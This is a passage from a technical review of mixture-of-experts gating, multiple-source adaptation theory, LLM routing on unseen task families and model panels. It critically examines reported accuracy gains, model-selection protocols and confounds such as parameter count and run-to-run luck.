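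DomainBed includes three rules for selecting a model. Training-domain validation picks the version that does best on held-back images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out selection withholds each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the withheld domains. Test-domain selection, also called oracle selection, uses images from the test domain itself. With ordinary training, the three rules gave average accuracies of 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9%. On TerraIncognita they gave 47.2%, 46.2% and 52.7%, so test-domain selection scored 5.5 points higher than training-domain validation, a difference nearly as large as GMoE's largest gain.

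Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that oracle selection favours methods with more settings to tune. A mixture of experts has several settings that a dense network lacks. Training-domain validation avoids using test-domain data to select models, though *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that it may not be the best guide to performance on new data.

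The GMoE results in the table above use training-domain validation. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on five of the datasets with a version of leave-one-domain-out selection, and the average gain over the dense transformer hardly changed, from 2.6 points to 2.3. Gains on individual datasets changed more, falling from 1.9 to 0.5 on PACS and rising from 0.5 to 1.7 on VLCS. Oracle selection therefore doesn't explain GMoE's advantage, but a gain of a point or two on a single dataset is not very stable.

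Design choices can also leak information from the test domains. GMoE has mixture layers in only two of its twelve blocks, both late. With the same gate in every second block, accuracy fell below the dense transformer's on all five datasets, by 10 points on OfficeHome and by about 4 on average. Li and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using late blocks, that rules about object parts belong to the later stages of processing. But their reported comparison uses held-out test domains, and if those scores guided the design, the remaining results would be somewhat optimistic.

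### Total parameters, active parameters and training

A mixture can use about as much computation as a dense network while having many more parameters. GMoE has 33.8 million parameters, and the dense transformer has 21.7 million. Only two of GMoE's six experts process each patch, so it uses roughly 24 million parameters per patch. Li and colleagues report 4.8 billion operations per image for GMoE and 4.6 billion for the dense transformer. The comparison therefore nearly matches computation but not total parameters, and the unused experts still take up memory.

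Pretraining is less of a concern because both transformers started from the same ImageNet weights, and each expert began as a copy of the feed-forward network it replaced. GMoE's training also added the balancing penalties and random noise in the gate, which might help by themselves. Tuning is harder to judge because Li and colleagues list the best learning rate and weight penalty on each dataset for GMoE but not for the dense model. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reuses these settings, the same transformer and the same number of experts, so any bias in the settings could carry over into later comparisons.

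Li and colleagues didn't compare GMoE with a dense transformer of the same size, 33.8 million parameters. A larger dense network might have gained as much as GMoE did. Extra parameters alone don't guarantee a gain, since the version with mixture layers in every second block had more parameters than GMoE and did worse than the dense network they tested. They also built a bigger GMoE, which scored 1 to 3 points higher than the small one, but they didn't compare it with a dense transformer of that size either.

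A training method called SWAD produced much of GMoE's improvement without any experts. SWAD averages the weights that one network passes through during training and keeps a single network for use. It raised the dense transformer's average over the five main datasets from 65.5% to 67.4%, close to the 67.9% of GMoE with ordinary training. When both models used SWAD, GMoE led by 1.1 points, down from 2.4 with ordinary training.

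*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes stricter controls. Its model, MESSI, has a higher average accuracy on new domains than GMoE with fewer added parameters and less computation, so size is an unlikely explanation for that improvement. To isolate the effect of the training method, the experiments also include the same mixture architecture trained with only the classification loss, and versions that each lack one component, such as sparse routing or load balancing. Similar controls would help separate the effects within GMoE.

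Rokah and colleagues did match total parameters, at 11.44 million for every model. Their dense network scored 87.86%, a mixture with all eight experts active scored 88.24%, and a sparse one with two active scored 88.16%. They conclude that mixtures and dense models generalise comparably, but they tested this only on new CIFAR-10 images from the same source, not on shifted data. The models also differed only in the final classifier, which holds about 2% of the parameters, so a large difference in accuracy was unlikely. The study doesn't contradict GMoE's results, but it suggests that gating itself has little benefit on familiar images when models are the same size. Although the sparse model used fewer operations than the dense one, it took about 50% longer per batch on a graphics processor, because sorting images among experts takes extra time.

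### Earlier tests at larger scale

Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) ran the first tests of sparse vision mixtures on shifted data in *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles*. They compared transformers with and without mixture layers at several sizes, all pretrained on 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Each mixture layer had 32 experts and used one for each image patch. At one medium size, the mixture had 393 million parameters and the dense network had 101 million, but the mixture needed only 5% more computation.

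*Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* shows a clear benefit for small models that disappears as the models get larger. The table shows how many points lower the mixture's error was than the dense network's.

| Model size | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (corruptions) | ImageNet-A (hard photos) | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 32-pixel patches | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Large, 16-pixel patches | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
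| Huge, 14-pixel patches | 0.2 | 0.0 | −3.2 | 0.0 |

The base model's gains are larger on shifted data than on ImageNet, but so are those of a better dense network. A straight line between the dense base and large models with 32-pixel patches roughly predicts that a dense network with the mixture's ImageNet error would have errors of 33.5% on ImageNet-C, 80.7% on ImageNet-A and 27.4% on ImageNetV2. The mixture's errors were slightly higher, at 34.7%, 82.5% and 27.8%. This comparison shows no effective robustness, though a trend line through two points is crude. On CIFAR-10, the base mixture had a lower error than the dense network on clean images (1.1% against 1.4%) but a higher error on corrupted ones (11.1% against 9.0%).

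Averaging predictions still reduced error in cases where gating no longer did. Allingham and colleagues split the experts of one mixture into two groups, ran each patch through both and averaged the two predictions. For the huge model, this lowered the error on corrupted images from 22.4% to 21.5% and required 16% more computation in fine-tuning. Two complete mixtures had an error of 21.4% but required 76% more computation. On ImageNet-A, splitting the experts lowered the error from 50.3% to 49.1%, which was still higher than the single dense transformer's 47.0%.

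## Gating specialists that were trained on separate domains

A gate can combine complete models that different people trained on different data, as well as experts trained jointly inside one network. For example, three hospitals may each have a diagnostic network but not be allowed to share the patient records used to train it. Nobody can train one network on all the records, but a gate could still weight each network's output for a new patient. Several theorems give conditions under which such a gate is safe.

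### Weighting specialists by likelihood

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, proposed weighting each specialist by how likely the input is under its training domain. If Dᵢ(x) is the probability of input x in domain i, and hᵢ(x) is the output of the specialist for that domain, the combined output is

h(x) = Σ zᵢ Dᵢ(x) hᵢ(x) / Σ zⱼ Dⱼ(x)

The constants zᵢ are nonnegative and add up to one. If zᵢ is the share of inputs that come from domain i, then by Bayes' rule, the weight of specialist i is the probability that x came from that domain. Suppose a photo is four times as likely among night photos as among daylight photos, and both kinds are equally common. The night specialist then gets a weight of 0.8 and the daylight specialist 0.2. Estimating Dᵢ requires only unlabelled inputs.

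Mansour and colleagues use a two-point example to show why fixed weights can fail. The right answer is 1 at point a and 0 at point b. One specialist was trained only on a and always outputs 1, and the other was trained only on b and always outputs 0, so each has no error on its own domain. A fixed average that gives the first specialist a weight of w outputs w at both points. Its error is 1 − w at a and w at b, so its mean absolute error on an equal mix of the two is 1/2 for any w. The density-weighted rule gives all the weight to the first specialist at a and to the second at b, so it has no error at either point.

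*Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) gives a similar example for cross-entropy. Each of p specialists has zero loss on its own domain, but any fixed average has a loss of at least log p on some mixture of the domains.

### One rule for every mixture of known domains

The main theorem assumes that each specialist has an expected loss of at most ε on its own domain, that the loss function is convex and bounded, and that each input has the same right answer in every domain.

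The easiest case is a known mixture, such as 30% daylight photos and 70% night photos. The engineer sets z to those shares. By convexity, the combined loss on each photo is at most the weighted average of the specialists' losses. Averaged over the mixture, this bound equals 0.3 times the daylight specialist's loss on daylight photos plus 0.7 times the night specialist's loss on night photos. Both losses are at most ε, so the average combined loss is also at most ε.

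If the mixture is unknown, setting all the zᵢ equal guarantees only a loss of at most kε for k domains. Mansour and colleagues prove that a better choice always exists. For any δ > 0, a single z, combined with a slight smoothing of the likelihoods, gives a loss of at most ε + δ on every mixture. The proof has three steps:

1. A fixed-point theorem shows that some z gives the rule nearly the same loss, γ, on every domain.
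2. On the mixture whose shares are z, the loss is therefore also about γ. But the rule is matched to that mixture, so the argument for known mixtures applies and γ is at most about ε.
3. The rule therefore has a loss of at most about ε on each domain, and so on any mixture of them.

The theorem does not show how to find z. Hoffman and colleagues supplied an algorithm that uses a small set of labelled examples from each domain to search for the z that equalises the losses.

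A fixed model's loss on a mixture is the weighted average of its losses on the separate domains, so doing well on every mixture requires no more than doing well on each known domain. The theorem also uses a modest comparator, the highest loss that any specialist has on its own domain. It does not compare the rule with one network trained on all the data.

Hoffman and colleagues made that comparison for digit recognition. They trained one specialist on photos of house numbers and one on each of two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. In *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2020), Cortes, Mohri and colleagues repeated the experiment but set the weights differently. They trained a classifier to predict which domain an input came from, because likelihoods are hard to estimate for images. By Bayes' rule, the classifier's probabilities can replace the likelihoods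 in the formula, which makes the formula a learned gate.

| Model | House numbers | MNIST | USPS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the specialists | 75.7% | 91.3% | 92.2% | 80.7% |
| Weighted by estimated likelihood | 91.4% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| Weighted by a domain classifier | 92.3% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| One network trained on all three | 90.9% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 93.3% |

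The classifier version has exactly the same accuracy on each dataset as that dataset's own specialist, so the gate must have recognised the source of nearly every image. That is easy here because the datasets differ in colour and resolution. The classifier version beats the single network by one point, but its three specialists together have about three times as many parameters as that network, since all the networks share one architecture.

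Gating helped less where the domains overlapped. Cortes and colleagues also predicted the star ratings of reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware. On an equal mix of the four, the mean squared error was 1.65 for both the plain average and likelihood weighting, and 1.59 for the domain classifier. Hoffman and colleagues had earlier found that likelihood weighting reduced the error more on the same data, from 1.74 to 1.61.

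### Inputs outside the known domains

Suppose there is a third point, c, that neither domain contains. Both likelihoods are zero there, so the formula divides zero by zero. Mansour and colleagues avoid this by adding the same tiny amount to each specialist's weighted likelihood, which makes the two weights equal at c and the output 1/2. The error is then 1/2 whether the right answer is 0 or 1, the same as for a plain average. One of the specialists must be right at c, but there is no way to tell which from the training data.

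When an input comes from a new domain, gating with a domain classifier can work worse than averaging the specialists. The classifier's probabilities add up to one over the known domains, so it cannot indicate that an input belongs to none of them. A classifier trained on day and night photos might give a foggy photo a 0.95 probability of being "day". The system would then rely almost entirely on the daylight specialist, with no evidence that this specialist can handle fog.

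Between a mixture of known domains and a wholly new one lie many intermediate cases. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a bound for any target distribution P:

loss on P ≤ [d(P, Q) × (ε + δ)]^((α−1)/α) × M^(1/α)

Here Q is the mixture of known domains closest to P, M is the largest possible loss, and α is any number above 1. The factor d(P, Q) measures how much more common inputs are in the target than in the mixture. It is an average of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) over inputs drawn from the target, and a higher α gives large ratios more weight. With α = 2, d is the ordinary mean, and as α grows without limit, d approaches the largest ratio. The logarithm of d is the Rényi divergence.

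Suppose the specialists err on at most 2% of inputs in their own domains, and no input is more than three times as common in the target as in the mixture. Ignoring δ, the bound with unlimited α is 3 × 2% = 6%, as in Li and colleagues' guarantee for mixture-of-experts layers. If we know only that the mean ratio of target to mixture frequency is 3, the bound with α = 2 is the square root of 0.06, or about 24%. If even one target input in a thousand could not occur in any known domain, d is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

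The bound is also close to the best possible. Mansour and colleagues construct a target that gives extra weight to the inputs on which the specialists fail, and show that the loss on this target nearly reaches the bound. The specialists in their construction are all identical, so no gate could improve on them.

Two of their experiments used targets that were not mixtures of the training sets. In the first, the data formed four clusters, and each of two specialists had trained on three of them. The target contained all four equally, which no mixture of the two training sets reproduces. But each cluster appeared in at least one training set, and no cluster was more than 1.5 times as common in the target as in an equal mix of the training sets. The density-weighted rule could therefore pick a suitable specialist for each cluster.

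In the second experiment, Mansour and colleagues trained two rating predictors, each on reviews of one kind of product, and tested them on an equal mix of reviews of two other kinds. The density-weighted rule could do significantly better than either predictor. They did not compare the rule with a plain average of the two, or with one predictor trained on both kinds of review, so the gain may come from averaging or from the combined data.

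### A robust gate for language models

*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) extends the approach to models that generate text. Each expert is a language model trained on one dataset and then frozen. For each whole passage, the gate assigns a weight to every expert, and the combined model gives the passage the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The weights must make the combined model's probabilities sum to one over all passages. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a model's average extra log-loss compared with the true distribution.

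The paper first proves a lower limit on the worst-case excess loss with fixed weights. Suppose three experts are perfect models of three datasets with no passages in common. With fixed weights, a passage from dataset k gets wₖ times its true probability, so its excess loss is log(1/wₖ). The weights add up to one, so at least one is 1/3 or less, and the worst excess loss is at least log 3, or about 1.10. If expert k has a divergence of εₖ on its own dataset, the limit becomes log Σ exp(εₖ).

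The second theorem shows that a single robust gate exists. The proof treats the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the mixture of datasets and the gate minimises the loss. On any mixture, the gate's divergence is at most

log Σ exp(εₖ) − overlap − diversity

The overlap term is large when the experts give similar probabilities to the same passages. The diversity term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the datasets' average divergence from the mixture. For an equal mix of three datasets with no passages in common, the diversity term equals log 3. If all the experts also have the same error ε, the first term is ε + log 3, so the bound reduces to ε.

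This advantage over fixed weights is limited. If all the test passages come from one dataset, the diversity term is zero, and without overlap the bound returns to ε + log 3. Even with perfect experts, no model can avoid the log 3 penalty on all three separate datasets, because its probabilities add up to one and it must give at least one dataset a total probability of 1/3 or less.

Cortes and colleagues also compare the gate with one model retrained on all the data, using an identity:

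average divergence from the separate datasets = divergence from the mixture + diversity

The argument from Cortes and colleagues doesn't establish an advantage for the gate, because it measures the two models by different quantities. They conclude that the retrained model's risk can never fall below the diversity term, and that the gate is guaranteed to do better whenever every expert's error is smaller than that term. But the identity holds for any model, including the gated one, and the guarantee compares the retrained model's score on the left-hand side with the gate's score on the first term on the right. A retrained model that fits the mixture perfectly scores zero on that first term. Cortes and colleagues do say that a modular model will not always beat a retrained one, and they prove that the two coincide for a class of simple models.

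Any advantage must then come from how real networks train. In an artificial task, one dataset contained sequences that count up and the other contained sequences that count down. The gated pair beat a single model with more parameters, even when that model had trained on the exact test mixture, unless one dataset heavily dominated the mixture. However, these were tiny one-layer networks, and a more capable network could work out the direction from any two neighbouring numbers.

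The larger experiments used Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages. At about 20 million parameters each, the gated model had a loss of 4.994 per token and the retrained model had a loss of 5.133. A mixture of experts trained jointly from scratch had a loss of 5.080. With three experts of 1.6 billion parameters each, the gated model had a loss of 4.734, compared with 4.829 for a retrained model of 4.9 billion parameters. These differences mean that the gated models assigned about 15% and 10% more probability to the actual next token than the retrained models did, respectively.

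In the smaller experiment, almost none of this gain can come from the gate, because an equal-weight average of the same three experts would have done nearly as well. The average gives each passage at least a third of the probability that the best expert gives it, and no gate can give it more than the best expert does. The average's log probability for a whole passage is therefore at most log 3 below any gate's. The passages had 128 tokens, so the difference is at most 0.009 per token, while the gated model led the retrained one by 0.139 per token.

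The lead must then come mostly from the experts, but their specialisation is only one possible reason. Each small expert trained on 80,000 passages, or about 10 million tokens, which is very little for a language model. Kim and colleagues found that ensembles of generalists also beat larger single models when data is scarce. Testing an ensemble of three generalists trained on all the data would show whether specialisation adds anything, but the comparison did not include one.

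Cortes and colleagues also tested the smaller models on seven mixtures of the three datasets, and the gated model's loss was 0.10 to 0.18 lower on each. These mixtures change only the proportions of known domains, so they don't test the models on a new one. The scores are also hard to reconcile. If the shares in two mixtures average out to an equal mix, their losses should average out to the equal-mix loss, but for two of the three such pairs the average is 0.13 to 0.16 too high. Both models show the discrepancy, so the test samples probably varied in difficulty.

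The robust gate also needs the whole passage before it can set the weights, so it cannot generate text word by word. Cortes and colleagues therefore trained a second gate to imitate the first using only the preceding text. The second gate did almost as well on the counting task.

### Day and night detectors

Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, tested a learned gate on photos that neither specialist detector had trained on. They trained one detector on daytime driving scenes and another on night scenes, with about 28,000 images set aside for each. They then froze both detectors and trained the small gate on the combined images. The gate uses the detectors' internal features to set one weight per detector for each image.

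They compared the gated pair with each specialist alone, with an ensemble that merges the two detectors' outputs by a fixed rule, and with one detector trained on both day and night images. They repeated the experiment with eight versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The table shows averages over the eight versions, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Day | Night | Dawn and dusk | Undefined |
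|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day specialist | 56.3 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 70.3 |
| Night specialist | 45.3 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 64.8 |
| Fixed ensemble of both | 55.8 | 51.1 | 55.3 | 73.4 |
| Gated pair | 56.5 | 51.8 | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| One detector trained on both | 56.3 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 73.6 |

The single detector did best overall, with half as many parameters as the gated pair. It beat the pair at night in all eight versions and at dawn and dusk in six. Together, the specialists were trained on the same images as the single detector, so dividing the data produced only a slight lead by day.

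The last two test sets were absent from all training, but neither is clearly a new domain. Dawn and dusk lie between day and night, and the gate mostly treated them as day. "Undefined" means the photo has no usable label for the time of day, so the set may include ordinary day and night scenes. Every model scored higher on this set than on any other.

Pavlitska and colleagues write that the gated pair matches or slightly exceeds the ensemble on both sets, but the ensemble scored higher on the undefined photos in all eight versions. The gate's scores on those photos also varied unpredictably. For one detector, two gate designs scored within 0.3 points of each other on day and night scenes, but 70.0 and 77.1 on the undefined photos. An engineer could not have identified the better gate for those photos from the day and night scores.

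### Language models built from separate corpora

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines separately trained parts into a larger language model, so that organisations can contribute to it without handing over their data. The method starts with a model trained on public web text. Each data owner then adds an expert by training new feed-forward networks on private text, alongside a frozen copy of the public ones. Experts trained without this shared frozen copy diverged too much to combine well. Shi and colleagues used seven collections to represent private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts.

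The gate needs no joint training either. Each expert has a list of numbers that starts as the average representation of documents from its collection and then adjusts during that expert's training. The gate scores an expert by how well this list matches the current token, and this score is a rough substitute for the likelihood in the density-weighted rule. A negative constant lowers the score of each private expert, so the public expert scores higher unless a specialist matches clearly better. This partly addresses the problem in the third point, because an input that matches no specialist goes to the public expert. But an unfamiliar input can still match the wrong specialist.

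On 31 tasks, FlexOlmo scored on average 41% better than the public model in relative terms, and 10.1% better than earlier ways of merging models, such as averaging their outputs or weights. The 41% gain mostly reflects the value of more data, since the public model had none of the seven collections. FlexOlmo also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. That comparison is fairer, and it suggests that keeping the collections separate did not hurt performance.

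The gains were largest on tasks related to the private collections, but the combination also improved on some benchmarks where no single collection had helped the public model. This is the best sign that the experts are useful together beyond their own corpora, although a model with several added experts also has more parameters than a model with one. The benchmarks are also not held-out domains, since general questions may resemble the web text or educational material in the training data. FlexOlmo allows a more direct test, because a user can remove an expert without retraining the rest. Removing the code expert and testing on programming would show how well the remaining specialists perform in a domain that none of them was trained for.

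## Routing questions to language models on unseen kinds of task

FlexOlmo's gate picks experts for each token inside one model. A router instead sends each question to one of several finished language models, which costs much less than asking several models and merging their answers. Routing can produce more correct answers than the best single model on kinds of task that appeared in the router's training, but on new kinds of task the evidence so far mostly shows lower costs rather than higher accuracy.

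### How a router chooses a model

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, describe the usual design. A text encoder turns the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. From this vector, a classifier estimates how well each model would answer and what the answer would cost. The router then picks the model with the highest estimated utility:

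utility = reward − λ × cost

The reward is the answer's score, from 0 to 1, and the cost is in dollars. The penalty λ sets how much accuracy the user would give up to save a dollar. Only accuracy counts when λ = 0, while at λ = 100 one cent cancels out one right answer.

One of the simplest classifiers, nearest neighbours, finds the 100 training prompts whose vectors are most similar to the new prompt's and averages each model's recorded rewards and costs on them. If these neighbours are programming exercises and one model solved 80 of them, the router estimates that the model has a 0.8 probability of solving the new exercise.

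A router can increase utility while reducing accuracy. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time at one cent per answer, and another is right 70% of the time at a tenth of a cent. With λ = 20, their utilities are 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. A router that sends every question to the cheaper model gains 0.08 in utility over the more accurate one but gets ten fewer answers right per hundred. On questions from a new domain, that gain can easily be mistaken for robustness.

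### Leaving out a family of tasks

Torti and colleagues used two collections of recorded answers, RouterBench (34,771 prompts and 11 models) and SPROUT (43,887 prompts and 13 models). Each collection combines several older benchmarks, called families, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. They held out each family in turn, trained the routers on the rest, and averaged the utility over 13 penalties from 0 to 500.

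| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours, text vectors | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Nearest neighbours, internal states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Family weighting, text vectors | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Family weighting, internal states | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

The ordinary nearest-neighbour router, in the second row, did no better than always using one model. It had scored higher than the best single model when the test family was also in the training data, with 0.7282 against 0.6994 on RouterBench and 0.8187 against 0.7868 on SPROUT.

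This happens because the router chooses a model based on the nearest training prompts. For a prompt from a familiar family, more than 95% of the 100 nearest training prompts come from the same family, so the router is in effect looking up which model does best on that benchmark. When that family is left out of the training data, a single other family supplies 78% of the nearest prompts on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT.

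That other family is often a poor guide. For each held-out family and penalty, Torti and colleagues identified the training family that best predicted the differences between the models' utilities. That family also supplied the most neighbours in only 7 of 91 cases on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. A training family chosen at random would be the best predictor in about 15 cases on RouterBench and 16 on SPROUT. The cases overlap heavily because every penalty uses the same prompts, but they give little sign that similar meaning helps in choosing a model for a new family.

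This goes wrong on GSM8K, whose nearest neighbours by text vector came mainly from MMLU. An MMLU question needs only a letter as its answer, while a GSM8K problem usually needs several lines of working, so costs recorded on MMLU are probably a poor guide to costs on GSM8K.

Torti and colleagues improved the router by replacing the text vector with a language model's internal state. They ran each prompt through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the state at the last token. The model was trained to respond to instructions, and its internal states seem to reflect what sort of answer a prompt calls for. The share of neighbours with the same answer format as the prompt (multiple-choice or free-form) rose from 76% to nearly 100% on RouterBench and from 59% to 90% on SPROUT. Format explains only part of the gain. Restricting the text-vector router to neighbours with the right format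 raised its utility to 0.6974 on RouterBench, close to the 0.7007 with internal states, but only to 0.7584 on SPROUT.

The other change, family weighting, adapts the domain-classifier gate to families of tasks. It uses the classifier's probabilities to weight each model's past results on the training families, rather than specialists' outputs. Several families can then influence the choice of model, whereas the nearest neighbours often come from just one.

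The gains from internal states are less general than they look from the averages. For the nearest-neighbour router, GSM8K accounts for almost nine tenths of the gain on RouterBench, and OpenHermes, a large set of general instructions, for about nine tenths on SPROUT. Utility rose in 11 of the 13 families, but on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, it fell from 0.5500 to 0.5149.

### Cheaper answers or better ones

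With the penalty set to zero, none of the routers that Torti and colleagues tested beat the best single model on unseen families.

| Method, with λ = 0 | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.7921 | 0.8445 |
| Nearest neighbours, text vectors | 0.7900 | 0.8035 |
| Nearest neighbours, internal states | 0.7854 | 0.8243 |
| Family weighting, internal states | 0.7921 | 0.8163 |

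On RouterBench, several routers tied with the best single model to four decimal places, most likely because they sent it nearly every prompt. On SPROUT, the text-vector router beat the best single model by 2.3 points when the test families were familiar but trailed it by 4.1 points when they were new.

The higher average utilities on unseen families therefore come from the settings where cost counts toward utility. On RouterBench, about nine tenths of the gain came from better cost estimates. When Torti and colleagues replaced only the text-vector router's cost estimates with those from the internal states, its utility rose from 0.6615 to 0.6965. On SPROUT, most of the gain came from better reward estimates, which made the router more accurate than its text-vector version but still less accurate than the best single model.

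The comparison with the baseline also somewhat overstates the routers' advantage when cost counts. Torti and colleagues chose the single model that did best on the training families, separately for each penalty, and it sometimes did badly on the held-out family. On RouterBench, the baseline's utility was 0.5445 at λ = 50 but 0.6167 at λ = 250. The utility of a fixed choice of models can only fall as the penalty rises, so the models chosen at 250 would have scored at least 0.6167 at 50 as well. Using them for the four penalties from 50 to 150 would raise the baseline's average from 0.6618 to at least 0.680. The routers with internal states would still be ahead, but by less. However, a user with no data from the new family could not have known to choose those models.

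A separate benchmark shows the same pattern for accuracy. In *SeLMRoute*, Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis (2026) built a router that describes each prompt by 16 judgements, such as whether it requires code or how many constraints it sets. They tested it with 20 small models on 15 datasets. On new questions from familiar datasets, it scored 72.6%, compared with 69.2% for the best fixed model. They then held out whole datasets, and after that whole domains such as mathematics, and compared routers that used five different ways of describing the prompt. These routers scored between 65.4% and 67.3%, all below the fixed model. The comparison slightly favours the fixed model, because they chose it using its scores on all the datasets.

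The router could also decline prompts whose descriptions were too uncertain, using a threshold set on familiar data. On unseen domains this raised accuracy only from 65.32% to 65.38%. The description of a prompt can be certain even when there is no evidence about which model handles such prompts well.

Routing does not always save money either. In another experiment, with 13 leading models and familiar datasets, their router was on average 2.7% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, but they could not establish that it saved money.

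### How much of the possible gain is luck

An oracle gate, which always picks a model that is right if there is one, scores 0.9189 on RouterBench, nearly 13 points above the best single model. Researchers often treat this gap as the room for improvement. If M models each answer a question correctly with probability p, independently of one another, the oracle's chance of being right is

1 − (1 − p)^M

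Suppose 11 models guess at random among four options. Each is right 25% of the time, but at least one is right 96% of the time, so that is the oracle's score. No router could come near it, because no model is more likely than another to be right on any question. The example is extreme, but more than three quarters of RouterBench's prompts are multiple-choice. Torti and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent opportunities may depend on the particular responses sampled, and that several responses per question would help to check this.

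Lee (2026) made such a check in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, using 294 questions that covered seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Fourteen recent models answered every question twice, with identical settings meant to minimize randomness, but 221 of the 4,116 model-question scores (5.37%) still changed.

| Scoring rule | Best single model | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
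| First run | 249 | 280 | 31 |
| Second run | 252 | 277 | 25 |
| Same model right in both runs | 245 | 274 | 29 |

Requiring two right answers lowered both the oracle's score and the best model's score, so the gap between them stayed about the same size. Run-to-run luck therefore doesn't explain most of the gap in Lee's data. It does make small gains hard to trust, since the gap changed by six questions between two identical runs. The best model also varied with the scoring method, and five different models ranked first under ten reasonable ways of scoring.

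Running each model twice also removes only some of the luck. For the 11 guessing models, the oracle's score would fall from 96% to 51%, still far above the 6% that each model would get alone under the same rule. A model that always answers "C" when unsure will be right by luck on the same questions every time. To separate this luck from skill, a tester needs new questions of the same kind, because a real strength should reappear on them.

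Without a learned router, a fixed table that assigns one model to each type of task improved 21 of the 29 questions that routing could improve. Splitting the table by language improved two more, leaving six. Lee chose the table on the same questions used to score it, and picking the best of 14 models on 42 questions per task type is bound to reward some luck. Each type of task also came from a single dataset, so the table may fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

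Perifanis and colleagues' results on questions kept out of training support the main point. The best single model scored 68.8% and their full router scored 72.1%. A router given only a question's broad domain, such as code, or medicine and other factual knowledge, scored 71.1%, so the domain alone provided about 70% of the full router's gain.

This helps to explain why routers lose their advantage on unseen families. A table by task type has no entry for a new type of task, so holding out a family removes the easiest part of the gain. The router must then do something harder, which is to predict which questions within an unfamiliar kind of task the usual best model will get wrong. More elaborate routers have made little progress on this problem even with familiar tasks. Lee cites a comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, in which the top five differed by an average of 0.22 points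 and the best trailed the oracle by 10 to 30 points.

### A router that beat the largest model

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result on unseen tasks. The researchers trained their router on five tasks and tested it on three others. They trained it with bandit feedback, meaning that it received only the score and cost of the model it had picked, as it would in real use.

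| Unseen task | Router | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP: short programming exercises | 68.24 | 68.62 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a passage continues | 83.72 | 83.96 |
| HotpotQA: questions that combine several facts | 46.29 | 40.93 |
| Average | 66.08 | 64.50 |

The whole margin comes from HotpotQA. On the other two tasks, the router did slightly worse than the largest model, GPT-4, which was also the best single model on both. HotpotQA is arguably the least novel of the three, because the training data included another set of factual questions, Natural Questions. The router had already beaten the largest model on Natural Questions by 43.01 to 29.15.

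For the two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, Wei and colleagues also used a different pool of six open models, without GPT-4, and they do not report each model's score. A smaller model in that pool may have been better at factual questions than the largest one. If so, the router could have learned this from Natural Questions and sent that model everything in HotpotQA. The result would then show that one model beat another, which a user could have found out with a small trial. Wei and colleagues report no margins of error either, and the average lead is only 1.58 points.

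Two earlier routers did much worse on the same three tasks, with averages of 44.55 and 52.45, so the bandit-trained router seems to handle the change of task better than they do. Over all eight tasks, its answers cost about a seventh as much as the largest model's, but the published average doesn't show how much of that saving came from the unseen tasks.

These experiments provide less evidence about specialists, since most of the models were generalists. Wei and colleagues leave routing among domain experts to future work. Their main pool included one clear specialist, Code Llama, a model tuned for programming. It solved 51.76% of the MBPP exercises, while GPT-4 solved 68.62%, so a router that sent programming questions to the specialist would have scored about 17 percentage points lower on MBPP than one that sent them to GPT-4.

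## Panels of language models compared at equal computing cost

A panel asks several language models, or one model several times, and merges the answers, whereas a router sends each question to one model. Many experimenters report that a panel beats a single answer from one model, but much of that advantage disappears when the single model gets a similar computing budget. These studies show whether a panel is a good use of computation, but only a few test whether it is more robust, because most measure accuracy on standard benchmarks rather than on shifted data.

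### Voting, debate and repeated sampling

In a vote, each model answers separately and the panel returns the most common answer. In a debate, the models answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote or a judge model determines the final answer. In a mixture-of-agents, several models write drafts and another model, the aggregator, merges them into one answer, without the gate used in a mixture-of-experts.

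The natural baseline for a panel of different models is repeated sampling from one model. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently each time. An engineer can ask it five times and take the most common answer. If five different models do no better than that, using different models has not improved the results.

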